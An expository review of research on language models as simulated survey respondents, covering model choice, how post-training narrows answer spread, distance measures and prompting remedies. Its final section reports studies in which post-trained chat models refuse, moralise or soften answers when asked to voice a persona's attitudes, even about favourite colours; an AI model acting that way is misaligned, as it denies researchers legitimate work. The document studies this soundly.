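# How model choice, alignment training and intended application change the survey and experiment answers of language models

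## Simulated respondents and the training stages of a language model

A simulated respondent is a large language model prompted to answer a survey or an experiment as a particular person would. A group of simulated respondents forms a silicon sample, a dataset meant to stand in for a human one. Researchers in psychology, economics, political science and marketing have tried such samples, mostly because they are quick and cheap. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) notes that Ipsos, Toluna and Qualtrics already market synthetic participants or panels. The answers depend on which model the researcher picks, how its developer trained it after the initial training on a large body of text, and what the researcher asks it to produce.

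The choice of model can greatly change the answers of simulated respondents. In a 2017 South Korean poll, a panel of citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) took 498 survey records from that poll, gave six language models each respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and asked the question again. With the same profiles, wording and settings, 28.7% of the simulated respondents who took a side wanted to resume construction when the model was DeepSeek-V4.1, and 89.0% when it was Qwen-3.8-flash.

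Neither figure matches the real panel, where the share was 57.0%, but a researcher knows this only because real people had already answered. A model that comes close on one question may also be far off on others. Claude-Haiku-5.5 came within six points of the panel on the reactors, but on eight other policy questions its answers differed from the Korean public's by 25 points on average, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4.1's did.

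### How a simulated respondent is made

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be picked.

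The researcher starts with a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should answer as. In the reactor study, the prompt began, in translation, "You are a South Korean citizen with the profile below", followed by a line of personal details. It then gave the question, the two positions in random order, and an instruction to copy out one of them. The software records the answer, and the researcher repeats the call for the next persona or the same one. The researcher then adds up the answers to calculate the share for each.

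Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, point out that this procedure assumes each call is one draw from the range of answers that people matching the persona would give. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call the procedure emulation. They contrast it with estimation, in which the researcher asks the model directly what share of people would choose each option.

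Researchers take a model's answers either from its probabilities or from its written replies. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, often read the model's probability for each permitted answer instead of sampling, which gives the shares that unlimited sampling would produce. Before looking at any results, they reworded the prompt until the probabilities of the permitted answers summed to nearly one. Grief-Albert and colleagues let the model reply in free text and had a second model sort the replies into the survey's options, because probabilities read from a list of options partly reflect the order of the list. The sorting adds some error, since the second model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 test cases.

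Prompts differ too. A chat model can be instructed to play a participant, but a model without chat training has to be given a document to continue. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore used an interview transcript that ends after the participant has described themselves as a Democrat and the interviewer has asked the survey question. These choices are part of the study's configuration, the full set of decisions behind a silicon sample. Cummins varied only four such decisions (model, temperature or reasoning effort, amount of demographic detail, and whether the model sees the items together or one at a time), which produced 252 configurations.

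### GPT-3 and algorithmic fidelity

The term "silicon sampling" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They worked with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2020, and the problem they set out to solve was that the people who write the internet are not a cross-section of voters. Write V for a vote and B for a person's background. The overall vote share is then

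P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

Without a specified background, GPT-3 supplies both P(B) and P(V | B), and its P(B) reflects whoever wrote its training text. Argyle and colleagues replaced the model's P(B) with backgrounds from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey with a representative sample. They turned each respondent's record into a short first-person backstory and used the model only for P(V | B), the probability of a vote given the background. This correction works as long as the model gets P(V | B) right, because reweighting cannot fix errors in that factor.

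They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the patterns of attitudes in a model's answers match those in human groups, and they proposed four criteria for it.

- Social science Turing test: readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
- Backward continuity: readers can infer from an answer the main features of the persona that produced it.
- Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the prompt, in form and tone as well as content.
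- Pattern correspondence: the answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do.

They set no numerical thresholds, and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

The tests in "Out of One, Many" were encouraging. GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and 2,873 people then judged the lists. The judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the list-writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with the one in three expected by chance. On presidential votes, GPT-3 gave an average probability of 0.391 of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with a share of 0.404 in the American National Election Studies (ANES). For Donald Trump, the figures were 0.432 from GPT-3 and 0.477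 from the ANES in 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 in 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended.

The person-by-person agreement on votes, 85 to 89% depending on the year, comes largely from easy cases, because the backstories included each respondent's party and ideology, which already give most votes away. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans. Among pure independents, where party is no help, it was 59%, 62% and then 53% over the three years, which is close to chance. Argyle and colleagues reasonably reply that political scientists also find this group hard to predict. In a harder test, GPT-3 saw a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and predicted the twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of questions was close to that in the human data, on average 0.026 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

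Researchers adopted the method quickly, but many used a different kind of model. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, describe the GPT-3 of the original study as an early base model with little alignment training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of text. Many of the later studies that Cummins reviews used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other chat models, which had much more alignment training. Grief-Albert and colleagues observe that the studies reporting failures relied mainly on such models, and that developers do not release the base versions of their most capable ones. So some of the disagreement over whether silicon sampling works comes from studies using different kinds of model.

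Aher and colleagues found an early example of the difference when they asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities. With the newer GPT models, most participants gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminium (660 °C). Earlier GPT models did not seem to have this flaw, and Aher and colleagues suspected that it came from training meant to make models more truthful.

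### What each training stage optimises

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text, largely from the internet, through the model and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of each token that came next. In symbols, training maximises the sum of log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) over the whole body of text. A model scores best when its probabilities equal the real frequencies. If 57 of every 100 continuations of some passage begin with "resume", the model does best by giving that word a probability of 57%. Lyman and colleagues call a model with this property well calibrated, and this calibration is the main reason to want a base model for a silicon sample. However, the frequencies come from online text, which includes false information and hate speech and was not collected as a sample of citizens.

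Modern base models have usually had some preparation for becoming assistants. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in the making of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the developers trained the models on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, a step they call midtraining, and deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The models still learn by predicting the next token in this step, but the developers chose part of the text to make the later assistant better.

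All training after this stage is post-training, and many papers call the result an "aligned" model. Post-training normally begins with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT. The developer collects requests paired with good replies and trains the model to make each reply more probable given its request. Lyman and colleagues explain that without this step, a model that receives a set of instructions is likely to write more instructions. After it, the model imitates replies that somebody picked as examples rather than text at large. Refusal training uses the same technique with pairs in which the request is unsafe or offensive and the reply declines it.

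Preference training uses comparisons instead of examples. The model writes several replies to one request, and a rater marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a separate reward model to those judgments and then trains the language model to score highly on it, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Both methods optimise for a rater's approval, and the comparisons don't record how many people would have given each reply. The rater can also be another language model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a 2026 study of Olmo 3, lists pairs judged by a GPT model among the roughly 260,000 used to train the family's chat version.

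Reasoning training rewards a model for correctly solving problems in mathematics or code whose answers a program can check. The model learns to write out intermediate steps before answering. Many papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An opinion question has no answer for a program to check, so any effect this stage has on survey responses is a side effect.

Developers also arrange the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models from one stage to the next. OLMo 2 went through instruction tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a separate alignment stage. Olmo 3 branches from a single base model into a "Think" line for explicit reasoning, an "Instruct" line for conversation, and an "RL-Zero" line that applies reinforcement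 learning to the base model without instruction tuning. A finding about "post-trained models" based on one developer's training sequence may therefore not hold for models trained with another's.

The recipes share a purpose. Developers generally want models that are helpful, honest and harmless, as Lyman and colleagues put it, and Ettinger and colleagues describe Olmo 3 Instruct as a model for typical user needs, with short replies and the ability to call other software. These goals do not include answering as a representative respondent would. Someone who asks a chatbot for information is better served by a reply free of prejudice, but a researcher who studies prejudice needs the model to express it as often as people hold it. Post-training also tends to narrow the spread of a model's answers. How much these effects matter depends on the purpose of the study.

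### Measuring the distance from human answers

Studies in this field report their results using a few measures, which are easiest to follow with an invented example. Suppose a question has four options, ordered from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose them, respectively. The table compares three sets of simulated answers with these people's answers.

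| | Shares (%) | Total variation distance | Wasserstein distance | Entropy (bits) | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | – | – | 1.85 | – |
| Model A | 70 / 20 / 5 / 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 10 / 30 / 20 / 40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 1.09 |
| Equal shares | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. For Model A, the differences are 0.30, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.60, so the distance is 0.30. This means 30% of the answers would have to move to another option for the two sets to match. The distance is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

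Wasserstein distance also measures how far the model's answers would have to move to match people's. The calculation adds up the shares from the first option onwards and compares the running totals. After the first three options, these are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for people and 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 for Model A. The gaps of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 sum to 0.55 steps on the scale. Model B has the same total variation distance as Model A, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.90 because its misplaced answers are at the opposite end of the scale.

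Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread over the options. It is zero when the answer is always the same, and with four options it cannot exceed 2 bits. The variance ratio is the variance of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, with the options numbered 1 to 4. A ratio below one means that the simulated respondents differ from each other less than people do. Some papers compare standard deviations instead, which makes the same gap look smaller. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that silicon samples kept about 24% of the standard deviation in the World Values Survey, which squares to a variance ratio of about 0.06.

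Spread should be reported with a distance, because Model B's entropy exactly equals the human value even though the model puts most people on the wrong side of the question. Distances should in turn be compared with a baseline. Giving every answer an equal share takes no knowledge of anybody's opinion, yet it beats Model A on both distances in the table. Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar result with real data. On 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center, equal shares had an average total variation distance of 0.27, and several of the models they tested did worse. For the reactor poll, Jang, Min and colleagues put the distance between two random samples from the same human distribution at 0.03, so a model could hardly be expected to do better.

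All of these measures are computed one question at a time, so they cannot detect missing connections between answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that a silicon sample could match the human shares on every question and still consist of respondents whose combinations of answers no human gave. They measured how far each real respondent's complete set of answers lay from the nearest simulated one. On two US social surveys, all six models they tested left real respondents without a close counterpart. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a procedure that draws each answer separately from the human shares and so ignores every connection between opinions. Argyle and colleagues called these connections pattern correspondence.

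## Why post-training narrows the spread of answers

After post-training, a model often gives the same answer every time a researcher asks the same persona the same question. Researchers call this mode collapse because the answers concentrate on the mode, the most common answer. The silicon samples in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* varied less than people did on every survey item. Much of the narrowing comes from what each training stage optimises.

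### The effect of rewards

In the earlier example, people answer a question in the proportions 40/30/20/10. A base model that has learned these shares scores best in pretraining, which adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the text. A model that put all its probability on the first option would get an infinitely bad score, because the other options also appear in the text and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

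Training on a reward instead maximizes the average reward, Σ q R, where q is the model's share for an answer and R is that answer's reward. Suppose a reward model scores the four answers 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The average is then 0.55 at the original shares and 1 if the model always picks the first answer. Variety itself adds nothing to the average, so training on the reward alone would end with a single answer.

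The penalty for moving away from the starting model works against this. Its standard form is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q log(q/p), where p stands for the base model's shares. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they separate. With a weight β on the penalty, training maximises

Σ q R − β Σ q log(q/p).

A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the optimum. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, on the condition that the shares add up to one, gives log q = log p + R/β + a constant. Taking exponentials then gives

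new share ∝ base share × exp(reward / β).

When β is 0.5, the multipliers are e² ≈ 7.39 for the first option, e ≈ 2.72 for the second and 1 for the other two. Multiplying the base shares by these numbers and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the third row of the table.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
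| Base share (%) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.85 |
| Share at β = 0.5 (%) | 73 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 1.14 |
| Share at β = 0.1 (%) | 99.5 | 0.5 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.05 |

A weak penalty for moving away from the original model preserves almost none of its spread of answers, and developers often use very weak penalties. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give 0.001 as a common value of β, the penalty's weight, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. At that setting, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They conclude that the optimum of this training objective is itself collapsed, so even perfect data and unlimited computing power would not prevent collapse. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction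 of the change than to its size.

Under the formula, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. Preference training would therefore preserve the base model's spread of opinions if raters scored every opinion equally.

Raters seem to have another preference that gets in the way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings, where both replies in a pair answered the same request and had the same score for correctness. Raters still tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, meaning the one to which a base model gave the higher probability. If the reward includes a bonus of α × log(base share) for typicality, the optimum becomes

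new share ∝ (base share)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward / β).

Suppose all four answers are equally good and α equals β. Each base share is then squared before rescaling, so 40/30/20/10 becomes 53/30/13/3. The most common answer gains share even though nobody judged it better. However, the ratings were of chat replies, so we can't infer from them how strong the bonus would be for survey answers.

### The effect of single example answers

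Instruction tuning uses no reward. It raises the log-probability of its training text, as pretraining does, so any narrowing has to come from the examples. If the training set held a hundred people's answers to one question, and 40 of them chose the first option, the model would score best by giving that option 40%. Instruction sets usually pair a request with only one reply, so the model scores best by giving that reply 100%. *SED-SFT* (2026) describes this as driving the model quickly onto a single path. Replies written by another model narrow the spread further, because they come from a distribution that may already have narrowed.

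Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several models and benchmarks that the range of outputs shrinks after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to the training neglecting patterns that are rare in the examples and erasing some of what the model had learned before.

Narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers can vary either less or more than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors. To reproduce the spread of human answers, developers could train a model on many people's answers to each question, but developers of assistants have little reason to do so.

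### Collapse on survey questions and random choices

Jang and colleagues tested for collapse on survey questions in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They paired 20 questions from Pew surveys with five personas, each with a specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran each of the 100 combinations 50 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 1. The model gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 of the combinations, and gave one answer more than 90% of the time for 80 of them.

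A real person would probably repeat themselves too, so repetition isn't necessarily an error. But the six attributes fit a large group of people who disagree with each other, and silicon sampling relies on calls to the model to reproduce that disagreement. With 100 personas and 100 questions, the calls didn't reproduce it, and the pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from Pew's results. Profiles taken from the people who had answered each question did no better, at 0.48, which rules out badly chosen personas as the cause.

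Jang and colleagues then ran a test that involved no opinions. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B in all 200. The model evidently processed the instruction, but treated the higher probability as a sign of the right answer.

Comparisons with base models link this behaviour to post-training. On five artificial targets of this kind, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 in the base version to 0.34 in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, so RLHF cannot be the only cause. Additional training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the Qwen2.5 base model and adds trillions of tokens of other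 text, stayed at 0.17.

One weakness of this comparison is that the base models saw three worked examples before each request and the tuned ones did not. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment in the same study by keeping the prompt fixed. They subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's, then added varying proportions of the difference to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the target grew from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that the tuning itself causes the collapse, at least in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the only size at which they could compare matched pairs.

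Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measured the same thing without any sampling. The prompt was "Give me a random integer between 1 and 30". For each number, the method multiplies the probability of each usual way of writing it by the probability that the model stops there, then adds the results. This gives the model's distribution before temperature or any other setting alters it. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was further from giving every number an equal share. The distance rose only slightly for SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.15 to 0.26. For Gemma 3 4B it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, just short of the maximum possible, and the tuned model put almost all its probability on 17.

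Random numbers and draws from a bag of marbles are useful tests because the right distribution is known. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) used the marble test. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones in the bag, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, where 50.2% would be correct. But the tuned version of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept more of its probability on the two colours. The chat version put 80% there, while the base version put only 38% there and the rest on other ways of continuing the sentence. A researcher who switches to a base model therefore gets more spread but also more replies that don't answer the question.

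### Which training stage does the narrowing

In the largest comparison, *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh could compare 20 of the categories with lists that American students had written for psychologists around 2004. On average, the top answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, 31% of the students wrote "oak".

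The two procedures differ because the students listed as many examples as they could, and naming a tree is a different task from giving an opinion. The census is still informative about training because Parikh also ran it on open models whose developers had released a version from every training stage. The table shows those results alongside two other stage-by-stage studies. Falling entropy, falling diversity and rising distance all indicate narrowing.

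| Model and measure | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy of one-word answers in bits (Parikh) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B, same measure (Parikh) | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B, same measure (Parikh) | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |
| OLMo 2 7B, distance from a stated target (Jang and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
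| Tülu 3 70B, diversity of poems in % (Zhang and colleagues) | 45.4 | 20.8 | 10.8 | – |

In Parikh's three model families, instruction tuning accounts for most of the fall in the spread of answers. Part of that fall occurs because the model learns to answer the question, whereas a base model may continue the text in many other ways. To separate this effect from a narrowing among the answers themselves, Parikh compared the probabilities of the most popular answers directly. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68% of the categories, against 17% by chance, and instruction tuning didn't raise that share. This suggests that instruction tuning mostly shifts probability towards an answer the base model already ranked first.

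Number choice doesn't follow that pattern. In Ansari's 15 pairs, only three tuned models kept the base model's top number. A likely reason is that online text has a standard example of a tree but no standard number between 1 and 30. The base models mostly favoured one number over others only weakly, so a slight push in training could change which number ranked first.

Preference training matters more in the other two studies. For OLMo 2, DPO added as much distance as instruction tuning had, and for the poems it removed about half of the remaining diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found both patterns within one family. Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its diversity in instruction tuning, while its Instruct line lost most in DPO, and the two ended up at a similar level. The stage that narrows answers most thus depends on the training data and the task, and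 a researcher cannot avoid the problem just by choosing a model that skipped RLHF.

The amount of narrowing also varies between models that share a pretraining run. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 do, but v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. Parikh also tested 25 models that let the user turn reasoning off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on.

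### High entropy without fidelity

Base models give a wider spread of answers, but an early study gives reason to doubt that this makes them better survey respondents. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 models. They gave the models no persona and recorded the probabilities of the answer letters (A, B and so on).

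Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of the initial pattern in the models' answers came from a bias towards or away from the letter A, rather than from the questions. All the models had this bias, and it was strong in the smaller ones. To cancel it out, the researchers put the options in every possible order, or in many orders for the longest lists, and averaged the results. After that, the base models' entropy was close to the maximum on every question. The entropy of people's answers varies much more by question. People split almost evenly on sex, for example, but most say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months.

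A model that always picked A, whatever the question, would look the same after this averaging, because each option is listed under A in turn. Near-maximal entropy can therefore mean that the model's answers don't depend on the question. It also distorts comparisons between groups, because a model that gives all options nearly equal shares will seem to best represent whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this relationship in several surveys.

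The entropy of tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, as it does for people, but the answers did not consistently move closer to the census. Only the larger models showed a clear improvement. The best of them, GPT-4, was closer to the census than to equal shares on 6 of the 25 questions.

These results concern a model's default answers, which persona prompts are meant to replace, and many of the models are now very old. The warning about entropy still applies, though. The three base models that Jang and colleagues tested already had trouble with spread, missing both of the uneven five-option targets by about 0.3 or more, and post-training made this worse.

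### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature can partly restore the spread of answers. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so T = 2 means taking square roots before rescaling. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, this changes 73/20/5/2 to about 51/27/13/9, much closer to the original 40/30/20/10, but with β at 0.1 the first option still gets 93% at the same temperature.

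Raising the temperature cannot correct severe collapse. In their 70/30 test, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferred answer was more than a million times as probable as the other. Restoring the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. On real survey questions, a temperature of 1.5 brought the answers only 0.015 closer to Pew's.

Many services also ignore the temperature setting. When Parikh asked for a temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 models kept varying their answers as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. The temperature a researcher reports for one of these models may therefore have had no effect.

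Raising the temperature makes answers more varied but not necessarily more realistic, because it pushes all answers towards equal shares without using any information about who holds which opinion. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured the correlations between people's results on different psychological questionnaires. In all three models tested, these correlations moved further from the human ones as the temperature rose above its default. Kumagae and Kaneko tried a range of temperatures and reasoning settings when searching for simulated counterparts to real respondents. Every model did worse at every setting than a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical model that reproduces the human shares and the correlations between questions.

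Changing the prompt from call to call works better. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona, which cut the distance from Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36. Because shuffling options can spread answers more evenly without making them more accurate, as it did with the census questions, the team also checked the differences between parties. Across questions, the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68, so at least some of the added variation reflected real differences between the parties.

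### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy that they call verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that post-training makes a model give the most typical reply to each request, and that the typical reply to a request for a distribution is itself a distribution. With the Tülu 3 model in the table above, this prompting kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity in poems after DPO, while the ordinary prompt kept less than a quarter.

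Zhang and colleagues also compared simulated donations with real ones. They took recorded conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children, and had a model play the person being asked. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations came closer to the real ones, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model they had trained on real conversations from the same set. The simulated donors still used more complicated language than people do.

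The request for probabilities matters. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one answer per call, they could not correct its bias by telling it about the bias, showing it examples or giving it a procedure for drawing at random. The procedure failed because its first step was to pick a random number, and the model did not pick numbers randomly. Asking for something unusual only makes the answers cluster on different items. In an earlier round of the census with 44 models, "durian" and "rambutan" made up 78% of the answers to a request for an unusual fruit.

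But when GPT-4o stated the shares, or listed 20 answers at once, it came within 0.03 of the artificial targets on average. It was less accurate on opinions, where nobody had told it the right shares. On the 100 Pew questions, verbalized sampling was 0.23 from the real results, and asking directly for the population's shares gave a distance of 0.22. That is half the distance of the persona method, but more than a fifth of the answers would still have to change to match the real results. Even on the 25 questions where the model's stated shares were least accurate, they were closer than persona answers, at 0.34 against 0.49.

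These prompts used no personas, so the improvement comes from having the model estimate answers instead of emulating respondents, and it does not make the simulated individuals' answers any better. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a method in between, where the model estimates the share of each answer for each persona and the researcher averages these shares. Software can also draw individual answers from the estimated shares, but drawing each question separately loses the connections between a respondent's answers.

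The shares a model states can also be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues had a model name US states and give a probability for each, and the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. This shows that the model can recover what it learned in pretraining, but a survey researcher needs the shares among people. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) asked precisely for the probability that a respondent drawn at random from a specified survey group would give each answer. Some of the resulting shares were close to the real ones, but others were off by as much as 23.5 percentage points.

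## Answering as an assistant: refusals, commentary and softened opinions

Post-training changes both what a model answers and how much its answers vary. When a persona prompt describes someone with an unpleasant opinion, a chat model may refuse to answer, lecture the persona, or write something milder than the prompt called for. Lyman and colleagues measured these reactions in two studies, testing both the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families.

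### Opinions about groups of people

The first study tested whether the models would do the task at all, without comparing their answers with people's. Each prompt described a person by one trait, stated that person's attitude to a group, and stopped where their opinion would begin. For example, one prompt described a gay person who dislikes straight people and ended "When asked my opinion on straight people I reply". The traits came from five categories (gender, race, religion, sexuality and political party), with favourite colour as a control. Each pairing within a category appeared in three versions (liking, disliking and neither), for a total of 450 prompts and 5,400 answers.

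GPT-4o coded every answer by responding to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text refused the task. On a sample of 450 answers, GPT-4o and three people agreed with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three people alone had a kappa of 0.75.

The base models only had to continue the text. The post-trained models got three versions of the prompt: the same text, a request to complete the sentence, and a request to complete it "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant".

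| Share of answers that | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | 2% | up to about 20%, depending on the prompt |
| moralise | about 1% | about 40% with the same text |
| speak as an AI assistant | under 1% | about two thirds; almost a quarter with the strongest instructions |
| fit the attitude in the prompt | nearly 80% | about 60% with the strongest instructions |
| express something negative about the group | about a third | about 9% with the strongest instructions |

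Stricter instructions cut the commentary, but refusals became more common. Lyman and colleagues suggest that the models refused instead of commenting. A researcher who tightens a prompt to remove commentary may therefore get more missing answers.

A third of the prompts specified dislike, and the base models gave negative answers at about that rate. This shows that they followed the persona, but it is not evidence that people talk this way. The base and post-trained models differed most when the persona disliked the group. They behaved much alike when the persona liked the group, and the post-trained models were slightly more likely to give an opinion that fit the persona when it was neutral.

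The controls suggest that the reluctance does not depend simply on how sensitive a topic is. Post-trained models were much less willing than base models to give an opinion of people whose favourite colour is, say, orange. Favourite colour produced some of the largest gaps, although one would expect reluctance about race and religion rather than colours. There was almost no gap for political parties.

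Lyman and colleagues then reran all the prompts, asking for an opinion on cargo shorts instead of a group of people. The gaps shrank, the differences in negative and harmful content were no longer significant, and the post-trained models were slightly more likely to give an opinion and to keep it consistent with the prompt. The reluctance therefore seems specific to judging groups of people, even harmless ones, with politics as an exception. It might have little effect on a study of attitudes to products.

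### Four words about each party

The second study did compare the models with people. It repeated the task Argyle and colleagues had given GPT-3, listing four words that describe Democrats and four that describe Republicans. The personas had the ideology, party, socio-economic status, age and gender of 1,322 people who had done the same task. Base models continued a first-person text that ended with the number 1 of a list. Post-trained models received the description in the second person, with an instruction to continue as though they were that person and reply with only four words.

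Refusals fell to less than 0.1% for both kinds of model. The instruction to be the person may have helped, and so may the topic, since political party had caused few problems in the first study. Both changed at once, so their effects can't be separated.

The post-trained models followed the format better than the base models. Four of the six wrote four words and stopped. Mixtral 8x7B added a sentence of explanation to each word, and Gemma 2 9B usually gave only one word. Five of the six base models wrote the four words and then kept writing. Llama 3 70B tended to write out the same task for the other party, while Llama 3 8B repeated background sentences until it reached its output limit. Lyman and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the first four words from each answer and dropped both versions of Gemma 2 9B, which left ten models.

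Neither kind of model came closer to people on every measure.

| Measure | Effect of post-training | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|
| References to social groups | fewer | post-trained |
| How easily GPT-4o could tell the writer's party | easier | post-trained, except for Llama 3 8B |
| Positive or negative tone | more positive, less negative | neither: post-training overcorrected the base models' bias |
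| Extreme words | fewer | base |
| Harsher words for Republicans than for Democrats | much smaller gap | base |

The second row matters for silicon sampling because it concerns backward continuity, Argyle and colleagues' criterion that readers can infer the persona from the answer. The base model's lists carried less information about their supposed writers, although base models are the usual choice for fidelity. The last row concerns political lean, where an even-handed assistant poorly represents a public that isn't even-handed. Both kinds of model matched human answers only to a limited extent. Lyman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model should depend on whether a study needs a particular viewpoint, a fixed format or a realistic distribution of attitudes.

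### How far the two studies carry

The first study probably overstates how much commentary a normal silicon sample would contain, because its prompts never told the post-trained models to play a role. A chat model that receives an unfinished first-person statement can easily, and reasonably, treat it as the user's own. One reply thanked the user for being honest about their preferences and identity. The second study's prompt did assign a role, and the commentary mostly disappeared.

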